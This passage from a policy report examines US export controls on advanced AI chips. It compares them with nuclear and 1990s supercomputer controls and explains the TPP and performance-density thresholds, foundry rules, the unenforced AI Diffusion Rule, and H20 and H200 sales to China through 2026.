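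Whether compute resembles electricity depends on the kind of compute. *Concluding Observations*, Elisa Harris's closing chapter in the volume that contains Lin's, compares nuclear, biological and information technology. She rates information technology the hardest to govern because most cyber weapons can be made without special materials or facilities, and because an estimated 15 billion devices were already connected to the internet. There were no choke points where a government could block the supply. By contrast, she counted 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and fewer than 10 that supplied the technology.

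Advanced AI chips do not fit Harris's description of information technology, because only a few companies can make the best ones, in highly specialised factories. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes compute as one of the few scarce inputs to AI that supply-chain controls can still affect, since China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people. By her criteria, AI chips are closer to nuclear equipment in scarcity but closer to ordinary computers in range of uses.

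The scarcity may not last. In the preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris 2016), the physicist Robert Rosner warns that "what is high precision today is run-of-the-mill tomorrow". A cheap laptop now has far more computing power than the Manhattan Project had when it built the first atomic bombs. If Rosner's pattern holds for AI chips, any fixed performance threshold will eventually cover ordinary equipment, and a government will have to raise it or start licensing infrastructure.

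Classifying compute as infrastructure would not rule out export controls. The Commerce Control List already has a section for telecommunications equipment, and compute could be licensed in a similar way. A cloud provider can also often identify its customers, keep records and cut off access, whereas a power company usually cannot tell what its customers use electricity for. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on international law and AI, proposes that states scale providers' duties to the severity and likelihood of harm, and to each provider's knowledge, control over the infrastructure, leverage over the customer and reasonable ability to act. These factors are a better guide than distance from harm alone, because two providers equally far from an injury may differ greatly in what they know and can prevent. The proposal supports placing duties on providers, but it does not show that every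 customer abroad should need an export licence.

### The uranium comparison

Some strategists want governments to track AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, partly to keep the chips away from terrorists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on nuclear experience, for purposes ranging from domestic safety rules to international institutions.

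An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares advanced AI models, which require advanced chips, to bombs, which require enriched uranium or plutonium, and notes that few actors have enough of either input. The United States and China together held more than two-thirds of the world's compute for building AI models. The article argues that the similarity ends there, because a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those steps. This somewhat overstates how clearly the steps separate military from civilian use, since France reprocesses spent fuel for civilian reactors. But inspectors have no sign as useful for AI, because training a commercial model and training a military one can involve the same chips doing the same kind of arithmetic.

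*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that restricting large quantities of AI chips would interfere with far more uses than restricting large quantities of uranium. A large amount of uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government gives up relatively little by restricting it.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the similarity itself. They argue that uranium enrichment was a physical bottleneck that was hard to get around, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and a determined state can match the leading models within months. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts compute as the closest equivalent to uranium and describes a concentrated industry, with one dominant chip designer, one dominant manufacturer and one supplier of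 the most critical machines. But it regards this concentration as temporary and notes reports of large-scale smuggling to China. More efficient algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have, while better software cannot greatly reduce the uranium needed for a bomb.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation* also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. This weakens the comparison but not necessarily the case for controls. Nuclear controls have largely failed if a state smuggles in enough material for one bomb, but a state that smuggles in a tenth of the chips it wanted may still be worse off than if it had bought them all. Chip controls can therefore have some effect even if some chips are smuggled, though they cannot guarantee the near-total denial that the word "non-proliferation" suggests.

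The comparison between chips and uranium holds for scarcity but is weak in almost every other respect. It shows that controls on inputs far removed from the eventual harm can sometimes be justified. It gives much less reason to think that controls on chips would impose as small a burden, or last as long, as those on uranium have.

### From electricity to a weapons model

The table below lists items that the weapons bureau from the earlier example might acquire and estimates how far each would take the bureau towards an AI model for missile design.

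| Item | What the bureau would still need | Who else uses it | Where a government might intervene later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Almost everything | Everyone | At nearly any later purchase |
| General cloud storage | Chips, a model, specialist data, engineers | Most businesses | At the purchase or rental of chips |
| One AI chip | Usually many more chips, then all of the above | Companies, researchers, students | When the buyer accumulates more |
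| 100–300 H100 chips | Data and engineers; more chips for a leading general model | Universities and smaller companies | At the user or project, if it can see them |
| Tens of thousands of chips in one cluster | Data, engineers and time to train | AI developers, cloud providers, governments | At the cloud provider, if the bureau only rents |
| A trained general model | Adaptation, test data, missile engineers | Possibly millions of people | At the model's provider, unless the bureau has a copy |
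| A model adapted for weapons work | Testing and manufacture | Weapons designers | At test sites and factories, mostly beyond foreign control |

Items closer to the missile are not always easier to control. A trained model is closer than the cluster that produced it, yet someone can copy it in minutes. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that export lists can cover models as software or as technology. However, a licence requirement does little once the file is public. The model adapted for weapons work is the easiest item to justify controlling, but if the bureau makes it at home, it is also the one a foreign government is least able to stop. This is the best reason for controlling the chips, even though they are further from the missile.

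The hardest case is a university with 100 to 300 H100s, which the Centre for Future Generations gives as an example of a harmless holding. The arithmetic supports the think tank on large models. Work that takes 30,000 such chips a month would take 300 of them more than eight years, and 100 of them about 25 years, even if the work divided perfectly. By then the model would be obsolete. But the same 300 chips could train many smaller, specialised models, some of which an army might want. The university's cluster is harmless mainly because of who runs it and what they use it for, and the small size of an identical cluster would do little to make it harmless if the weapons bureau owned it.

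Quantity can affect legal duties. The nuclear export understandings exempt shipments of less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year. Under the chemical treaty, a site must make an annual advance declaration if it will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention give inspection thresholds of 10 kilograms, one tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. In all of these cases, officials had already listed the substance because of what it is, and the threshold only exempts those who handle small amounts.

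A single AI chip likewise meets the definition of a dual-use item if armies can use it, and having 30,000 of them does not change that. Quantity affects whether the chips could be a major or key element of a military capability. It also affects how many innocent buyers a control would reach, since few organisations want 30,000. But quantity does not show that the owner has a military purpose. The largest clusters mostly serve commercial AI developers, so a rule based on size alone would single out commercial companies first. To distinguish them from the weapons bureau, a government would also need to know who was using the chips.

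It would also have to count how much compute each customer accumulates, not just the size of each shipment. Nuclear exporters faced a similar problem with equipment, and the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev. 2/Part 1* records the principle that nobody should be able to defeat the controls by transferring an item as component parts. For compute, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments towards managing how much compute someone accumulates and uses. The Centre for Future Generations favoured monitoring of that kind in 2024, but acknowledged that chips did not yet have the features needed to check their location and use. Shipment size alone would not distinguish a seller who sends 200 chips to each of a hundred universities from one who sends a hundred batches of 200 to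 a single cloud provider that joins them into one cluster. Both would have exported 20,000 chips, but only the second would have given one customer the chance to use them all together.

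## When computing power can be controlled: the test used for supercomputers

The United States required licences to export computing power decades before anyone sold an AI chip. By the 1990s, buyers were already joining small machines together to match large ones that needed a licence.

The early controls covered supercomputers. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, traces the concern over them to the mid-1970s, when the American firm Cray Research began selling them. Japan learned to make them in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to restrict sales to most other countries. According to Johnston, the restrictions worked until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large, there were few of them, and they needed prolonged support from the manufacturer. Personal computers had none of these features,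 and the US government stopped requiring licences for the first of them in January 1985.

The government then had to decide where between the PC and the supercomputer to draw the line. The Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that export controls on computers rest on three premises:

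1. Some problems of great national security importance need high-performance computing. Without it, people cannot solve them, or can solve them only in a severely degraded form.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue these applications or similar ones.
3. High-performance computers have features that allow effective control.

Like Wassenaar's criteria, the first premise requires more than a military use. The use must need a supercomputer, so an army's payroll doesn't count, because a slower machine could run it. The country must also be able to use the results. As Goodman and colleagues point out, a supercomputer that helps to design an advanced fighter is of little benefit to a country that cannot build the aircraft. If either condition fails, there is no reason to control the computers. If the computers are uncontrollable, a government may have an excellent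 reason to restrict them but no way to do so.

### Finding a threshold

The study measured computing power in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the unit that American rules then used. The figure comes from a machine's hardware specifications, so it is only a rough guide to how fast the machine will run a particular program.

A threshold is too low if anyone can already buy faster machines, because licensing officers then do a lot of work without stopping anyone. Goodman and colleagues therefore set a lower bound for the threshold at the speed of the fastest computers that governments could not control, or of the fastest in the countries of concern, whichever was higher. They judged controllability by a machine's size and age, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it, and the price of the basic version.

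Upgrades were especially hard to control. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a server with two processors for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy the two-processor version, which was below the control threshold, and add processors later without the manufacturer's help.

A threshold can also be too high, if machines below it are fast enough for the military work it is supposed to hinder. To find this upper bound, the researchers asked people in defence programmes for the least powerful computer on which they could still do their jobs. Current use would have been a poor guide, because engineers move to faster machines whether or not their work requires them. The designers of the F-22 fighter did so, although the design did not need a supercomputer. But the evidence for the upper bound was thin, because the team reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications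 in about three months and had time for interviews on only a small fraction of them.

For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. It found a group of military research and development applications that started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have passed the test. A threshold of 3,000 would have been futile, and one of 9,000 would have left computers good enough for some weapons research uncontrolled.

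That gap was closing. Goodman and colleagues expected computers of about 7,500 MTOPS to become uncontrollable by late 1996 or 1997, and computers above 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. If they were right, after 1997 no threshold could restrict access to the computers needed for the least demanding weapons research, and within a few years the same would be true for the least demanding military operations.

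While a gap exists, a government still has to choose where in it to set the threshold. It can set the threshold near the bottom and control everything it is able to control. Or it can set it just below the least demanding military application, which frees some trade without reducing security. Goodman and colleagues allowed for an even higher threshold where the market was large and the government would give up control over only a few applications.

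### What the auditors found missing

The Clinton administration relied heavily on the study when it relaxed the controls in January 1996. Civilian buyers in 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, could now get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers and weapons programmes there needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The number of licences approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. By September 1997 buyers in China had acquired 77 of the computers without individual licences. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

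The auditors summarised the Stanford study as predicting that 7,000-MTOPS machines would be available worldwide by 1997, and they found two serious gaps in it. First, Goodman and colleagues had presumed that some computers would leak to countries of concern and that stopping the leaks would cost too much, but had not calculated the cost. They were also vague about how many units of a product it would take for manufacturers to lose track of it, saying this might happen at 200 or at several thousand. Second, the government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with these computers, but the study covered only American military uses.

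The principal author replied that the US government did not systematically collect the data needed for such an assessment, and that the study had recommended gathering them. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but a weaker defence of the administration, which raised the thresholds without one. The study had also acknowledged that controllability is hard to define exactly. Control is a matter of degree, and the burden people will accept depends on how much they fear the export.

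Officials justified raising the thresholds again in July 1999 by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that nobody had clearly defined these terms, which appear in no law or regulation. Officials also had not specified which security interests the controls protected or how a foreign military would benefit from computers at each speed. GAO therefore could not judge whether the new thresholds were justified.

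Part of the dispute was over what counts as availability. In 1998 GAO looked for foreign manufacturers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales, and Japan and Germany had controls of their own. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, thought GAO was wrong to focus on foreign manufacturers. In testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), he argued that thousands of American machines, many of them second-hand, were already circulating in Europe and Asia, and that Washington could not realistically control them. GAO and Reinsch could both be right, because a laboratory in Beijing might have no foreign manufacturer to buy from and still get an American server from a dealer in a third country.

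Reinsch also acknowledged at the U.S. Senate hearing that officials had first asked what was controllable and only then considered national security. The auditors wanted the reverse. The officials' order makes some sense for licensing, since a requirement that stops nobody is useless however great the danger. But assessing the danger is useful even when controls would fail, because a government that knows what a rival can do with freely sold computers can at least prepare its own forces.

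The military need was also disputed. Reinsch denied that computers were a "choke point" for weapons production, because the United States had built the weapons then in its arsenal with machines slower than 1,000 MTOPS. An Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, agreed that a new nuclear state could produce rudimentary designs on personal computers, but found that China's nuclear programme stood to gain more than any other from faster machines, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a congressional investigation of China, judged that China was already using such machines for nuclear weapons work but also needed suitable software, weapons test data and reliable production. Computing power helps most where a country already has these other inputs.

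### Ordinary computers overtake the thresholds

A 1998 follow-up study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computing had plenty of military applications, but it was increasingly hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that controls could severely delay.

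McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the thresholds over the decade. The main steps were:

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries (2,000 for military buyers) |
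| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries (6,500 for military buyers) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

Officials mostly followed the mass market. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected 26,000-MTOPS computers with eight ordinary processors to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 figure matched a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium chips. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 definition of a supercomputer.

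Even these increases did not keep up with what a buyer could assemble. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the speed at which a single machine then needed a licence. One Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising a system built from clusters of workstations. An advisory committee had examined three replacements for MTOPS, but none would have solved this problem, because each computer in a cluster could stay below any limit on single machines.

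A cluster was less capable than a supercomputer with the same rating. Goodman and colleagues had noted in 1995 that the networks between workstations were usually 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside more tightly built machines. Clusters therefore did well on work that splits into independent pieces but badly on tasks such as weather prediction. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were also harder to run than to build. Still, clusters were good enough for the auditors to call the whole control system ineffective, two years after they had criticised the Stanford study for lacking evidence that computers were uncontrollable. This supports the study's forecast about the direction of change, but it does not establish that 4,000–5,000 MTOPS was the right lower bound in 1995.

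In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on high-performance computers, partly because there was no meaningful way to measure the machines, but a 1998 law required him to keep the controls. Wassenaar's members approved another measure of computer speed in December 2005.

### Applying the test to AI chips

By most of the study's criteria, AI chips look more like the workstations of the 1990s than the supercomputers of the 1980s. They are small, they reach users through server makers and dealers, and owners can keep adding more. A single large data centre may hold tens of thousands of chips, while even the most confident computer manufacturers expected to lose track of their machines at a few thousand units.

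Two differences make AI chips easier to control than the powerful computers of the 1990s. First, few companies make AI chips, whereas the processors in those computers were also used in office workstations, and nobody could withhold them from a whole country. Second, the AI chip itself needs a licence, so linking many of them together does not evade the rule the way linking PCs did.

Training a leading AI model also takes thousands of chips. A weapons laboratory in 1996 might have needed only one diverted server, but a laboratory that wants 30,000 AI chips has to find many sellers or some very large shipments, as well as the network equipment to connect the chips. Controls are easier to evade for specialised models that can be trained on a few hundred chips.

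Neither advantage is permanent. Goodman and colleagues warned that controls could fail if the industry moved to "basically uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine into powerful systems. AI chips would become such blocks if enough came from manufacturers the United States could not control, or if ordinary computers reached the threshold. The second-hand market also matters. One supercomputer manufacturer told the researchers that customers removed half its systems within four years.

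Remote access complicates the lower bound. In the 1990s the main worry was where a machine went, and official visits to exported computers usually confirmed only that they were still there, not how they were used. By the study's logic, computing power that a country of concern can rent without restriction is already available to it, so a threshold for hardware sales that ignores rentals is too low to achieve much.

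The three premises call for different evidence today:

- **Military need:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls by linking advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Examples of such uses are not sufficient. The test requires an estimate of the least computing power that each important application needs, and of how much worse the result would be with less.
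- **Ability to use it:** For each country of concern, a government would need to know whether its armed forces and weapons laboratories have the data, engineers, software and factories to turn computing power into a working capability. The auditors asked for this in 1998 and again in 2000.
- **Controllability:** This requires figures on how many chips reach forbidden buyers, how much extra those buyers pay in money and delay, how good the domestic substitutes are, and how much compute people can rent. One good year would not settle the matter, because the figures change with each generation of chips. Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to recalculate both bounds at least every twelve months.

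## How the rules define a controlled AI chip

American export rules now measure AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), a successor to the MTOPS figure of the 1990s. An exporter can calculate TPP from a specification sheet without running the chip. The thresholds are in ECCN 3A090, whose full text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In November 2026 BIS changed which destinations need a licence and tightened the rules for chip factories, but Morrison Foerster's list of the changes does not include the speed thresholds.

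### TPP and performance density

The basic formula is:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. Chipmakers usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

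Bit length matters because chips can run faster at lower precision. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers might perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is 4,800 either way. If the TPP differs between formats, the highest one counts. The exporter must use the highest speed the manufacturer claims for "dense" arithmetic. Manufacturers also advertise "sparse" speeds, often twice as high, for calculations that skip zeros, but these don't count.

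The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

The two numbers together place a data-centre chip in one of two parts of the entry:

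| TPP | Performance density | Part of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The second part, 3A090.b, covers a middle band of chips. Exporters of data-centre chips in this band may be able to use Notified Advanced Computing, a licence exception BIS created in 2023 that lets them notify the agency of a planned sale instead of applying for a licence.

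ECCN 4A090 covers a computer or circuit board if any single chip inside it meets the control threshold. A server with one H100 is therefore covered, but a room full of chips below the threshold is not, whatever their combined speed. Some computers already fall under another entry, for example because they perform encryption. In 2023, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries so that the restrictions on a controlled chip also apply to these computers when they contain one.

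### An H100, an H20 and two gaming cards

The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds and approximate silicon areas.

| Chip | Peak dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Silicon (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 at 8 bits | 5,288 | 609 | 8.7 |
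| RTX 4080 (gaming) | 390 at 8 bits | 3,120 | 379 | 8.2 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for 3A090.a, so it is controlled under that paragraph whatever its density. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. The density limit below that threshold is 3.2, and the H20 is under that too. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its capacity for AI arithmetic disabled.

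The thresholds left Nvidia few other options. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls outside the entry only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Chipmaking machines can print only about 860 square millimetres in one piece, so a single-piece chip has to stay below 2,400. Just below that TPP, it still needs about 750 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2. The H20 is close to the fastest chip that fits these limits. The density rule also makes such chips expensive for their performance, because the buyer pays for a lot of silicon that adds little computing power.

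The entry exempts gaming cards and other chips not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4080 qualifies, although its density of 8.2 would put an otherwise identical data-centre chip in 3A090.a. The RTX 4090 has too high a TPP for the exemption, but its exporter may be able to use the notification procedure. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

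The phrase "designed or marketed" makes a chip's classification depend on what the manufacturer intended and advertised, which is unusual in an entry otherwise based on measurements. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines discourage descriptions of this kind. The exemption covers a large consumer trade, but a buyer could still fill a data centre with gaming cards without changing their classification.

### Why BIS dropped the limit on connections

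The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered chips with both a bit-weighted speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate on and off the chip of at least 600 gigabytes per second. It had no density measure. Slower chips could fall under a lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, which began at 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

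Connection speed was a sensible criterion because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip with slow links spends more time waiting. But because the entry covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could keep a chip outside it by changing just one. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. The company cut the link speed to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes per second, to make the H800. Both modified chips lost some efficiency in large clusters, but the H800 could do as much AI arithmetic as an H100.

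In October 2023, BIS removed the connection test and rewrote the entry around TPP and density. The change put the A800 and H800 under control immediately. BIS had received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, and one commenter argued that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but said it was simplifying the calculations anyway.

The density test closes a loophole that a speed limit alone would leave open. Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into eight equal pieces and sells each as a separate chip. Each piece has a TPP of 1,978, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire the eight back together. But each piece also keeps the original density of 19.4, so all eight are still in 3A090.a. Cutting the chip into ten would bring each piece down to 1,582, just below the 1,600 floor and outside the entry. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many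 chips, using slower links than those inside the original chip. The floor is a compromise, since without it the entry would cover small, efficient processors in many kinds of ordinary equipment.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China and Macau. It now covered three country groups, which BIS uses for arms embargoes, national security concerns and missile concerns, except for close partners in those groups. Nvidia then needed a licence to sell an A800 to China or send an H100 to a customer in many third countries.

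### Memory chips and factories

AI chips work with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Paragraph 3A090.c controls HBM stacks that move more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. A stack that delivered 800 gigabytes per second from 120 square millimetres would be covered, because it would move about 6.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Exporters need a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo. The paragraph does not cover memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, because 3A090.a and 3A090.b deal with those products. The HBM control is meant to stop a Chinese chip designer from buying the memory separately and pairing it with a processor made in China.

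Factories present another problem. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know how fast a customer's design will run, and the customer may lie. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume the worst. If a logic chip uses an advanced manufacturing process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, the foundry must treat it as a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The 2025 text gave it three ways to do so:

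1. A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorised", supplies a datasheet or statement showing that the chip is below the thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same statement about transistors.

The transistor count is a stand-in for speed that a factory can check without trusting its customer. It multiplies the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, for example, a chip of 250 square millimetres has 25 billion and passes. An H100 has 80 billion. For chips without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which allows for ordinary processors getting bigger. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

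Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries could count as authorised without individual approval, provided they had no parent company in an embargoed country and agreed to give the foundry information to pass to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). From April 2026 they were also supposed to have applied for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. Designers can keep their authorised status for 180 days after applying.

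In November BIS limited how designers in places where AI chips need a licence can overcome the presumption. Its stated concern was companies from certain countries using advanced factories in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and their remaining options depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based. A low transistor count may no longer be enough for these companies to overcome the presumption. This burdens honest designers of products such as car processors, but it closes a route for Chinese firms to avoid US export controls on AI chips by having a foreign foundry make their designs.

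### Quotas that BIS never enforced

While BIS was tightening the rules for factories, it also tried to control where finished chips went worldwide. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a and 4A090.a to every country and also covered the weights of some AI models. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, while embargoed countries, including China, would have remained largely shut out. Most countries would have fallen in between, each with a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

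TPP was designed to classify individual products, but here it was used to ration a country's total supply. The limit of 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s, at 15,824 each. Limiting the total addressed a weakness of 4A090, which doesn't cover the combined performance of multiple chips. But it also meant that a friendly government's computing plans would depend on an allocation set in Washington.

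Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The agency objected that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them "to second-tier status", according to the research company Kharon. The law firm O'Melveny (2025) also lists concerns about innovation and access to foreign markets.

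The government did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For eighteen months the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that the government had promised not to enforce, and exporters could not be sure which of the rule's smaller provisions still applied. A few have survived, including, according to Morrison Foerster, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The licence requirement again covers the three country groups of 2023, plus five countries added because of the risk of diversion.

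### The H20, the H200 and sales to China

The rest of the policy on China has depended more on individual decisions than on the thresholds. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to need no licence under 3A090. BIS can do this by telling a company in writing that a particular product now requires a licence. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chips sold to China.

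In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20.

BIS put the new policy into the regulations in January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review when the buyer is in China or Macau. Besides the laboratory tests and customer checks, the Federal Register notice requires exporters to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

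Under that cap, a manufacturer that had delivered a million H200s to American customers could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. This is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years.

The policy also treats the same buyer differently depending on where the chips will be installed. A company in Shenzhen can apply for H200s under the milder review, but if it wants to install them in its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS presumes that it will refuse the application. The milder review covers only chips exported from the United States, so a seller cannot use it for chips sent directly from Taiwan to China. BIS says the independent tests confirm that the chips match their stated specifications, and Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the laboratory can check a sample from each batch. Bringing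 the chips to America also let the government charge a 25 per cent tariff on arrival, which Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) gives as the reason for the detour.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese buyers had American licences by then, but deliveries were still negligible.

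Beijing was holding up purchases too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China approved them individually. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. That seems to conflict with the January policy, whose milder review applies only to users in China and Macau. BIS can still approve other sales, though, because a presumption of denial is not an absolute ban.

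On 17 November 2026, a day after BIS released its new rule, Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. It had sold $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace", but his remark does not establish why the company stopped.

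As of early December 2026, the obstacle to H200 sales is not a legal ban. Nvidia could still apply for licences, because the January review policy is not among the provisions that BIS listed as changing in November. Faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, remain under a presumption of denial.

### Speed as a stand-in for danger

The thresholds make it clear which chips are controlled, since two engineers with the same datasheet should calculate the same TPP. But TPP does not depend on how the customer plans to use the chip.

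TPP is also an incomplete measure of how useful a chip is for AI. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, which means running a trained model, so the H20 is much better at inference than its TPP suggests. This helps to explain why the government restricted a chip that its thresholds had not covered, and why the 2026 policy includes a limit on memory bandwidth.

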